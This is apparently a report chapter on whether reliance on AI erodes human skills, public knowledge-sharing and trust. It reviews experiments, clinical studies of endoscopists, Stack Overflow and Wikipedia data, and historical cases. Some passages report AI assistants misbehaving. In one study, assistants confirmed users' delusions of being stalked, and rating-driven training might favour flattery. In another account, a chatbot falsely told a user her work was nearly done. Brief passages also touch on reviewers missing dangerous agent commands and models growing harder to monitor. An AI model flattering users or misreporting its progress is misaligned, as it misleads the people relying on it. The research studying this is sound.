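Lai and colleagues assume that k is not negative, so that higher trust leads to more controversy. They reason that people pay more attention to a system they rely on, and react strongly when a machine they thought nearly perfect makes a mistake. They call this assumption a modelling choice, not an empirical finding. Many people would expect higher trust to reduce controversy, because a trusted institution usually gets the benefit of the doubt.

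The choice makes the link between trust and controversy a balancing feedback. Controversy lowers trust, lower trust reduces attention, and less attention reduces controversy. In the simulations, strengthening this link made the system slightly more stable across the whole range tested, although a much stronger link would cause growing swings. If lower trust increased controversy instead, the feedback would be reinforcing.

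Whether a society recovers can depend on the sign of k. Let a = 0.65 and b = 0.03, both in the middle of the ranges that Lai and colleagues use, and let g = 0.96. The strongest link they tried is 0.5.

| Effect of higher trust on controversy | k | Growth factor G | After a scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifies it, as Lai and colleagues assume | 0.5 | 0.90 | The effects fade |
| None | 0 | 0.96 | The effects fade more slowly |
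| Dampens it | −0.5 | 1.003 | The effects grow |

Lai and colleagues have not yet fitted any of their parameters to data, and researchers would need to estimate k from surveys taken before and after real scandals. The sign of k could differ between institutions. People might forgive a trusted hospital for an AI error but punish a trusted newspaper for publishing a fake.

In most of the simulations, k is so small that it has little effect, and the system becomes unstable when g reaches about 1. The danger then comes almost entirely from controversy that generates more controversy, which could happen to any institution, with or without AI.

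### When AI's errors spread

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, derive a similar condition for false information. People pass errors to one another, AI systems learn from what people write, and the systems then feed errors back to people. Errors die out if

(1 − v)[(1 − m)r + m(1 − f)] < 1

where v is the share of errors that people remove at each step by checking or forgetting, m is the share of their information that comes from AI, r is the factor by which social networks amplify errors, and f is the share of AI errors that a regulator filters out. With v = 0.2, m = 0.3, r = 1.5 and no filter, the left side is 1.08, so errors grow. Filtering out more than a third of AI errors would stop the growth.

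By Bos and Bosi's own formula, AI cannot cause instability while v stays fixed, although they present the loop between AI and society as its source. Errors can grow only if (1 − v)r is greater than 1, and in that case they would also grow among people who had no AI. Removing AI would make the example worse, raising the left side to 1.2, because AI replaces some of the gossip that social networks amplify.

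AI could still cause the instability by making people check less. If v were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the left side would be 0.945 and errors would die out. A society that removed 30% of errors at each step would therefore be stable, but would become unstable if reliance on AI reduced that share to 20%.

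## Experiments and clinical studies of skill after AI is withdrawn

The models of skill loss depend on how fast people lose a skill while they use AI and how fast they regain it when they stop. Several research groups have let people work with AI for between ten minutes and several months, and then tested them without it.

### Students who asked for the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The students attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on set problems and then took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT.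 The remaining classes had a version of the chatbot that had the correct solutions in its instructions and gave hints instead of answers.

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with books alone, but 17% lower on the exam. The students with books averaged 32 out of 100 on the exam, about 5 points more than those with the ordinary chatbot. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged.

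The ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, but its mistakes explain little of the harm to students' learning. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students relied on it as a crutch, and their most common message to it was "What is the answer?" These students did not think they had learned less than other students.

The 17% figure compares these students with other students, not with their own earlier ability. They had missed some learning rather than lost a skill they once had. Park and colleagues used this result to set a rate of forgetting in their model, and they write that students who kept up partial practice "recovered fully". But those students, who were given hints, never fell behind, and an exam at the end of a session cannot show a recovery.

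### Ten minutes with an assistant

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments. In the first, both groups worked through twelve fraction problems, but one had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each solution. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and both groups were given three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

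Part of this gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants could pass that threshold with AI's help. This rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with a test before introducing the AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap (76% against 89%), and the AI group skipped 8% of questions, compared with 1% in the control group.

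Each experiment took about a quarter of an hour, which is far too short for a skill to fade. Frigerio and colleagues cite research suggesting that unused cognitive skills halve in weeks to months. A skill that halves in three months would shrink by about 0.005% in ten minutes. The AI group had missed ten minutes of practice, and perhaps they were also less willing to make an effort. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they lost no money by giving up. A person whose job was at stake might have tried harder.

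Liu and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI also reinforces itself through perceived effort. Once people have seen AI finish a task in seconds, working unaided feels slower and harder than before, so they hand over the next task more readily, and unaided work then feels harder still. They did not test this, but could have done so by offering the assistant again after the last three problems and recording who accepted it sooner.

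How people used the assistant seems to have affected how well they did without it. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who ignored the assistant solved 89%. The groups had done equally well beforehand, but only on three easy problems. Participants also chose how to use the AI, so the more determined ones may have asked for less help.

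AI can also leave people knowing more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI then scored about 6 percentage points higher on a test without it, and their lead was just as large a week later. They had used AI mostly to explain difficult concepts, and only 16% had it draft text. They also broke the test rules more often, which may have inflated the first result. By contrast, a trial by Barcaui (2025), which Liu and colleagues cite, found that undergraduates did lastingly worse after coursework with AI.

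The experiment that drew the most attention provides less evidence about skill than the others. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded brain activity through the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different brain regions is linked. After three sessions, some of them wrote without the tool, and they remained less engaged. But only 18 people took part in this fourth session, including some who had written unaided and now switched to ChatGPT. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue for a more conservative interpretation, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports similar warnings from other scientists. Brain activity is also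 a poor measure of writing skill, because a person can be less engaged in a task without having become worse at it.

### Polish endoscopists

Endoscopists are a better test of whether experts lose skill than students and online volunteers, who are mostly still learning or have little reason to care about the task. During a colonoscopy, endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen while they look. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, which concerned adenoma detection during colonoscopy.

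Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres used it only on certain dates, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

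This was a before-and-after comparison and not a trial, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back.

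Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. But the later patients were also somewhat younger, which would tend to lower it, and Zhou thinks that other differences probably remain. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of ordinary results to follow unusually good ones, though that would not explain why the rate fell at all four centres.

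In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. Since AI usually raises detection in trials, one simple explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that exposure to AI had made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, and that trials comparing the same doctors' work with and without AI therefore exaggerate its benefit.

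Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because the doctors did nearly as many unaided examinations after AI arrived as before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without it. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as bringing the whole bowel lining into view. A habit of attention might return within days of switching the AI off, whereas a faded skill could take months. The Polish centres kept using AI, so the study could not distinguish between these explanations. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe the study as a way of generating hypotheses.

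### After the AI was switched off

A Norwegian trial did switch it off. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (Polyps include adenomas and other growths.)

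| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI, but the trial is weak evidence for this. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. AI had not helped these doctors, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, in which case they had no reason to get worse without it. The trial also pooled all the examinations after AI, so a dip in the first few weeks might not show up in the average.

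To measure recovery, researchers must first establish that skill was lost and then keep testing the same people as they work without AI. Neither colonoscopy study did both. The Polish study found a possible loss but did not go on to test for recovery, while the Norwegian study followed doctors after AI was withdrawn but found no clear loss.

### What airline pilots kept

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. Park and colleagues report that pilots steer by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes of a typical airline flight. They also summarise simulator studies by Casner and Schooler, in which pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill but did much worse on cognitive tasks. Between 38% and 44% failed basic tests of situational awareness, or keeping track of where the aircraft is and what it is doing.

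Park and colleagues attribute the contrast to practice. Pilots still take off and land by hand, but automation has taken over nearly all the tracking. If so, a few minutes of practice per flight can preserve a skill for decades. Movements may also simply be easier to retain than judgements, in which case a few minutes a day might do little to preserve a doctor's skill at reading scans. The evidence on manual skill is also mixed, since Budzyń and two co-authors, in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, cite a study in which heavy automation had weakened it.

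The failure rates also don't measure how much skill pilots lost on average. Park and colleagues treat 38% of pilots failing as a 38% loss of capability, because nearly all of them had once mastered the tasks. But the average loss could be much smaller or larger than 38%, since a pilot who narrowly fails after losing a little skill counts the same as one who has lost a great deal.

The pattern is still worrying for human oversight. A person who supervises an automated system needs to notice when something is wrong and work out what to do, and these skills are closer to the ones that faded than to the ones that lasted.

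### Skill lost and skill never learned

An endoscopist with 28 years of experience who becomes careless has earlier skills to return to, but a trainee who has always had AI to point out the growths may never have developed them. Medical educators have begun to call the trainee's problem "never-skilling". Besides switching off the AI, a hospital would have to give the trainee first-time training, with teachers, supervised cases and years of work.

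Losing a skill and never learning it can look alike in a test score. Without AI, the Turkish students scored lower than other students, and the Polish doctors found adenomas less often than they had a few months earlier. But the students had never mastered the topics, and presumably could still have learned them the following week. The danger for a society is that a whole generation never learns a skill. The skill could then disappear even if no individual ever lost it, as with the forty experts who retired one by one.

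Little of the evidence on trainees is alarming so far. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six endoscopists and report that training with AI improved the quality of their later colonoscopies, but in such a small group, differences in talent could easily explain this. In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but when it was turned off, most of this gain disappeared after adjustment for patient differences. They had not measurably improved in about 17 months. That could mean that AI had held back their learning, but Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies anyway. Telling these explanations apart would require a comparison group of trainees who never used AI.

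A programming team can also fail to develop a shared understanding of how its code works. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes research on "cognitive debt", some researchers' term for a team's fading understanding of its own software. If AI wrote the code and nobody read it closely, the team has no earlier understanding to refresh. A competent programmer can still study the code, so the loss becomes serious when the team no longer has one. The paper also mentions a survey of 299 science and engineering students, in which researchers propose the same loop between delegation and fading skill as in the mathematical models. A survey cannot show whether delegation or weak skill came first, since students who struggle from the start may also delegate more.

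People who once had a skill usually regain it faster than they first acquired it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this on himself in the 1880s by memorising lists of meaningless syllables. A month later he remembered almost none of them, but relearning a list took him about a fifth less time than learning it had, a difference psychologists call "savings".

The models of skill loss leave out savings, the faster relearning of a skill once known. In the equations of both Park and colleagues and Frigerio and colleagues, a former expert whose skill has dropped to 0.2 improves at the same speed as a beginner who has just reached 0.2. If the former expert is faster, groups that depend on AI could return to unaided work more easily than the models predict. Faster relearning had this effect in Lambiotte's model. But findings from relearning syllables may not apply to surgery or law, and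 savings help only people who once learned the skill.

### An experiment to test for hysteresis

Krakauer's proposed experiment would raise and lower people's access to AI step by step. Another design would vary how long people use it. Researchers could test a large group of endoscopists without AI, then randomly assign them to use AI for zero, three, 12 or 24 months. They would then withdraw the AI and retest everyone on the first day, after a week, and after one, three and six months.

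The shape of each recovery curve would help to identify why performance had dropped. Recovery within a week would suggest lapsed attention, while slow recovery would suggest faded skill. If the doctors who had used AI for two years started lower than the others but recovered fully, the loss would be reversible, at a cost the hospital could calculate. If they levelled off below the doctors who had never used AI, some of the loss would be lasting, or would at least take more than six months to reverse.

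The curves would also show which model of relearning is more accurate. Frigerio and colleagues assume that a person working unaided improves at a rate proportional to 1 − H, where H is unaided skill, while Park and colleagues assume the rate is proportional to (H + 0.01)(1 − H).

| Unaided skill when AI is withdrawn | Initial speed of recovery (Frigerio and colleagues) | Initial speed of recovery (Park and colleagues) |
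|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

The two columns use different units, so only the order within each column is meaningful. People who have lost the most skill initially recover fastest in the first model and slowest in the second. A few months of data could rule out at least one of the models.

Recovery under a ban on AI does not rule out hysteresis, though. In these models, people regain their skill if they are made to practise, and the trap arises from how much they use AI when they are free to choose. The experiment therefore needs a further stage, in which researchers offer AI to everyone on the same terms and record how much each person uses it. If people who had used AI for two years settled at a much higher level of use than those who had never had it, and stayed there, that would be evidence of bistability. If the two groups' use converged,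 there would be no sign of a trap. Since people copy their colleagues, researchers should assign whole departments to each condition.

Such a study would need about 28,000 colonoscopies, more than five times as many as the Norwegian trial collected in three and a half years. Reliably telling a detection rate of 30% from one of 35% takes about 1,400 colonoscopies in each group, and the study would test four groups five times. Using recorded examinations would be more practical. If every doctor watched the same recordings, with a known number of growths, differences between patients would not affect the comparison, though the test would not measure how well doctors handle the camera.

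The length of the study is a harder problem. The AI tool used by the two-year group would probably improve a lot during that time, so the researchers would have to freeze the software or accept that the groups had used different tools. Trainees have no earlier skill level to return to, so the researchers would also need a separate comparison between trainees who learn with AI from the start and those who learn without it.

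## What has been observed where AI is in wide use

Experimenters can take AI away and see what happens, but only for a few people and a limited time. Public forums, encyclopedias and preprint servers record what far more people do, and their records cover the years since AI chatbots became widely available in late 2022. AI companies can also study their users' conversations. These records show real changes in behaviour but seldom show what caused them.

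### Questions that nobody posts

Activity on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, was already declining before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It fell from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Six months after the release it was down to 40,000, a drop equal to nearly three years of the earlier decline.

To estimate ChatGPT's part in this, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four forums that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming forums, one in Russian and one in Chinese, which should have been less affected because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at early on. Relative to these forums, activity on Stack Overflow was about 25% lower by the end of the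 six months. This is probably an underestimate, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions.

The decline extended well beyond beginners. People with 1 to 100 previous posts wrote about 20% less than expected from the comparison forums, and those with more than 100 wrote about 15% less. Among experienced users, answers fell more than questions. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that an answer earns less recognition when fewer programmers visit the site. If so, the decline would reinforce itself, because programmers have less reason to ask questions where fewer people answer, but the researchers did not test this.

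The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reports later counts from Stack Overflow's public database.

| Year | New questions | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | About 15% a year since 2020 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 73% |

In July 2026 the site received 1,442 questions, less than 1% of its peak of 207,204 in March 2014. That was a third more than in June, but one month's rise does not show that the decline is over.

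Stack Overflow's decline accelerated every year in percentage terms, but this is weak evidence that the decline feeds on itself, because the ordinary spread of a new product could also cause the acceleration. If programmers leave the forum when they take up AI, and nobody leaves because it has become emptier, the share still using it is 1 − A, where A is the share who have taken up AI. If A follows the S-shaped logistic curve common for new products, the share still using the forum shrinks at the proportional rate kA, where k measures how fast AI spreads. That rate is low at first, rises with A and levels off at k. Stack Overflow's record has roughly this shape. Questions halved between January and July 2026, a pace of about 75% a year, which is close to the fall in 2025.

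AI is also not the only possible cause. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* points out that a 2023 strike by the site's moderators and changes to its policy on AI content also disrupted the series. The site also had a reputation for hostility. PPC Land cites a study of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. But programmers had complained about this for years and still posted more than a million questions a year.

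AI's initial effect of about 25% is fairly well established, but nobody can use the comparison forums to measure its share of the much larger fall since then. After mid-2023, capable AI models became available in Russia and China, and AI became much better at mathematics, so AI probably affected those forums as well.

### Lost, or moved out of sight

A drop in questions on a programming forum does not always mean that public knowledge has been lost. A programmer may have asked an AI system something the forum had already answered, in which case the public has lost almost nothing. Another may have worked out a new fix with the AI's help and told nobody, so the fix exists but other people cannot find it. In other cases, perhaps nobody worked out a fix at all.

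Kallel and El Louadi say the missing knowledge may have moved to private chats, companies' internal wikis or AI training data. They conclude that figures from a single platform cannot show whether knowledge has moved or people have stopped producing it.

Lost knowledge is easier to recover when it sits in private chats than when it was never produced, because a company that owns millions of chats could publish the useful parts. But while that knowledge stays hidden, the effect on collective reasoning is nearly as bad as if it didn't exist, because other programmers cannot correct an answer they never see.

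In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), Han, Kim and colleagues used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The loss of basic questions was concentrated in subjects that already had many posts, from which AI could learn the answers. This is the pattern to expect if AI mostly repeats what programmers have already written down. It is fairly reassuring, because those answers still exist.

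Han and colleagues go further and conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists. Their percentages do not support this. The number of questions on the whole site fell by 92% between 2022 and 2025. If Python questions fell by as much, the number of advanced ones would have fallen by about 70%, even though they made up 54% of the Python questions that remained. Advanced questions are the most likely to produce something new.

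Problems that did not exist before ChatGPT would better test whether knowledge has only moved or is no longer shared at all. Faults in a newly released program are new to everyone, so researchers could measure how long programmers at different firms take to fix the same fault and compare this with similar faults from before 2022. Fixes should still spread if the knowledge has only moved, perhaps through AI systems that have learned them, but if it is no longer shared, each firm would have to discover the same fix for itself.

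The forum's archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers still exists. It could help programmers rebuild a public body of knowledge, but it describes older software, so it becomes less useful as programmers move to newer tools.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has changed much less. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, asked the model behind the early ChatGPT to write encyclopedia articles with the same titles as popular, recently created Wikipedia articles. They then divided the real articles into those it imitated well and those it imitated badly. (Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, who helped develop the model of knowledge collapse, were part of the team.)

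After ChatGPT's release, new articles that it could imitate well fell behind the others by about 29,000 views a month. They also fell behind by about seven edits a month, though that difference could be due to chance. In the researchers' adjusted figures, activity on the well-imitated articles hardly changed, and the gap opened mainly because activity on the other articles rose.

*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) covers English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. According to the paper, editors had been spending a declining share of their effort on discussion and governance, and a shrinking core of editors did more and more of the governance work. ChatGPT's arrival brought some short-term changes but did little to alter these trends.

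Readers may be leaving Wikipedia faster. Human page views in 2025 were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to a Wikimedia Foundation report cited by the Pew Research Center. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, blames AI chatbots and AI summaries in search results.

If Wikipedia loses readers, it could eventually lose editors too. People have typically become editors by reading an article, noticing a mistake and clicking "edit", according to *Wikipedia at 25* (2026), an essay by Henner, a former chair of the foundation's board. Having fewer editors could in turn make articles worse and drive away more readers. Henner reports that new registrations fell by 36% between 2016 and 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37%. The decline began six years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have started it, but Henner argues that AI has accelerated it. His figures show how rising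 output can hide a shortage of successors, much as the country with forty ageing experts could go on getting the job done until the last one retired.

### Conversations that distort judgement

Falling activity on a website is weak evidence of how well people think. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more direct evidence in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person holds false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values.

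One example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is worthless scrubland. It might pressure them to rank jobs above wildlife when they otherwise wouldn't. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

Transcripts rarely show whether any of this happened, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for it. They had an AI model rate that potential, from none to severe, in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality was the most common, found in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). In some of these, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. Severe ratings for value judgements and for actions were rarer, but each occurred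 in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

Even at these low rates, if people held 100 million such conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. The risk also varies by topic. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software.

The exact rates are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. A model could rate a moderate case as severe and still be within one level, and a few such errors could considerably change a rate as low as 0.076%.

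The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Conversations about risky topics such as relationships became more common, but the share also rose within those topics.

Sharma and colleagues cannot say what caused the sharp rise. Anthropic had released new models shortly before it, but the increase took several months, which a release alone would not explain. Users may have grown more willing to confide in the assistant. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. As AI makes fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people leave ratings to complain about them, so troubled conversations would make up a larger share of rated conversations even if they had not become more common.

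Users rated conversations with disempowering potential more favourably than average, which suggests a self-reinforcing loop. If a company trains its AI to earn good ratings, the AI could become more likely to flatter and direct people, who might then rate it highly again. Sharma and colleagues tested one part of this loop with a preference model, a program that companies use in training to predict which answers people will like. Selecting answers with this model did not reduce the share of disempowering ones or raise it much, so the test did not find the loop, though it remains possible.

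The study also does not show that people are losing the ability to judge for themselves. A person who has been misled can still reason well later, and Sharma and colleagues explicitly separate being misled from a loss of capacity. They also analysed each conversation in isolation. To find out whether people who delegate personal decisions become less able to make them, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and sometimes ask them to decide without AI.

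### Mistakes that do not change habits

In some of the mathematical models, people who notice AI's mistakes check it more or use it less, which limits reliance on it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this balancing feedback is strong. The study used diaries, interviews and visits to follow 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025.

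Even serious errors rarely changed the habits of people who felt that AI had made them more capable. A business owner asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting and she had to make the presentation herself, but she did not consider giving up AI. A medical student said "It isn't supposed to be reliable" and was not bothered after receiving investment advice that contained an invented figure.

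Many of these people worried that AI was making them less capable, but they did not plan to change how they used it. One caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

The study is small, and Beacock and colleagues deliberately recruited people who already used AI every day, so anyone who had given it up after a bad mistake would be missing. It also measures how much people use AI, not how often they check it. Someone who expects mistakes may use a chatbot constantly and still verify everything important.

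The approval records from Claude Code come closer to measuring oversight, but the high approval rate is hard to interpret because even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all commands if nearly all were harmless. A more informative result is that reviewers in Anthropic's test missed most of the dangerous commands. Their performance declined over a session, which could reflect fatigue or growing trust. That decline does not show how people change over months of experience, when they might become careless or learn which commands deserve attention.

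The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier AI models, the most capable ones, are becoming harder to oversee.

### Institutions push back

In 2025 a Korean Wikipedia editor developed WikiVault, an AI tool used mainly to translate articles from English. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) report in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* that only 55 editors used it in its first ten months, but they produced 11% of new articles and 27% of added content with it. Articles began to arrive faster than the community could review them, so editors organised extra reviewing and later limited the tool's use.

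This balancing feedback worked partly because editors could see the problem. Wikipedia's software labels every edit made with WikiVault, which showed them how much AI-assisted text was arriving and who was adding it. Song and colleagues count this visibility among the conditions that let the community adjust its rules. The software does not label text pasted in from an ordinary chatbot.

Other communities have set stricter limits on AI. English Wikipedia decided in March 2026 to block AI-generated content, and Stack Overflow banned AI-written posts within a week of ChatGPT's release. The ban may have protected the quality of Stack Overflow's answers, but it could not stop programmers from asking their questions elsewhere.

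Scientists face too many new papers. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still reached 42,152 in October.

Submissions doubled in two years, which is average growth of about 3% a month. They rose 4.4% in October, so the cap did not visibly slow the growth. The cap does not affect the many people who submit only one or two papers a month. But submissions might have risen more without it, and one month is too short to judge.

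The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under the authors' names. Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains the work. The conference still received 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions, but the videos may help reviewers identify authors who cannot explain their own results.

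In the equation for a profession with a backlash, the tipping point disappears only if the response is strong enough. Institutions in these cases did respond, sometimes within months, but it is unclear whether their responses are strong enough, particularly at arXiv and STOC, where the pressure has kept growing.

### Decline without a test of recovery

Of these records, only Stack Overflow's shows a clear acceleration. Its activity also dropped abruptly after ChatGPT's release, but the sign of a tipping point is a large response to a small change, and the release was a large change. Wikipedia's losses look like a decline without acceleration, and the data showing a rise in troubling conversations with Claude cover only a year.

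None of the records shows a failure to recover, because AI has not gone away for long enough to allow a recovery. Even a ban may not be a clean test. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite research showing that when Italy blocked ChatGPT, more people there began using tools that can bypass such blocks. A long outage or a steep price rise would be more informative. The decline would be reversible if programmers then returned to public forums within weeks, but it would be a sign of hysteresis if they stayed away.

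Stack Overflow's early history gives reason to doubt that an almost empty forum must stay empty. Its first testers posted four questions in July 2008, and by January 2010 programmers were posting nearly 45,000 a month. Very low activity was therefore not a stable state before AI chatbots. The founders had advantages that a revived forum might lack, including a widely read blog and a supply of programmers used to solving problems unaided. But today's low activity may last only as long as programmers have an alternative they prefer to asking in public.

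## Historical losses and recoveries

No society has yet had to recover a capacity it lost to AI, but societies have lost trust, technical skills and self-government for other reasons. Records of some of these losses span decades or even centuries, and they give an idea of how long such losses last and what people needed to reverse them.

### Mistrust that outlived its cause

Slave traders shipped people out of Africa for more than 400 years. At first raiders and armies captured most of the victims, but as the trade went on, people also had to fear those close to them. In the 1840s the missionary Sigismund Koelle asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had taken just over 40% of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20%.

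Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, tested whether the mistrust created by the slave trade has lasted. They combined a 2005 survey of about 21,700 people in 17 African countries with estimates of how many people slave traders took from each ethnic group. People whose ethnic groups lost more members to the trade had less trust in their relatives, neighbours and local councils. If one group's losses were a standard deviation larger than another's, its members' trust was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower. The effect is modest, and losses to the slave trade account for only about 1% of the variation in how much people trust their neighbours.

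The cause could also run the other way, if groups that were already suspicious sold more of their own members. To test this, Nunn and Wantchekon used distance from the coast. People south of the Sahara did not trade overseas before the slave trade, so living near the sea should have affected their trust only by exposing them to slave traders. In Africa, people whose ancestors lived nearer the coast are less trusting today, while in Asia and Europe distance from the coast has no clear relation to trust. When they used only the part of each group's losses that distance predicts, the result was much the same.

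They also found that people who move take their mistrust with them. The history of their ethnic group affects their trust at least twice as much as the history of the place where they now live. The mistrust apparently persists because parents pass it on to their children and because weaker institutions give people new reasons for it.

The survey took place about a century after the trade ended, but Nunn and Wantchekon point out that the effect may still be fading slowly. They cite research on Germans' attitudes to government intervention, which estimates that differences created by 45 years of division will take 20 to 40 years to disappear. At the same ratio, the effects of a 400-year shock would take roughly 180 to 360 years to fade. A survey after 100 years would therefore find them even if they were fading, so it does not prove that mistrust is a second stable state. Repeating the survey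 a generation later would help distinguish these possibilities, because the gap between groups should shrink if the effect is fading and persist if mistrust sustains itself.

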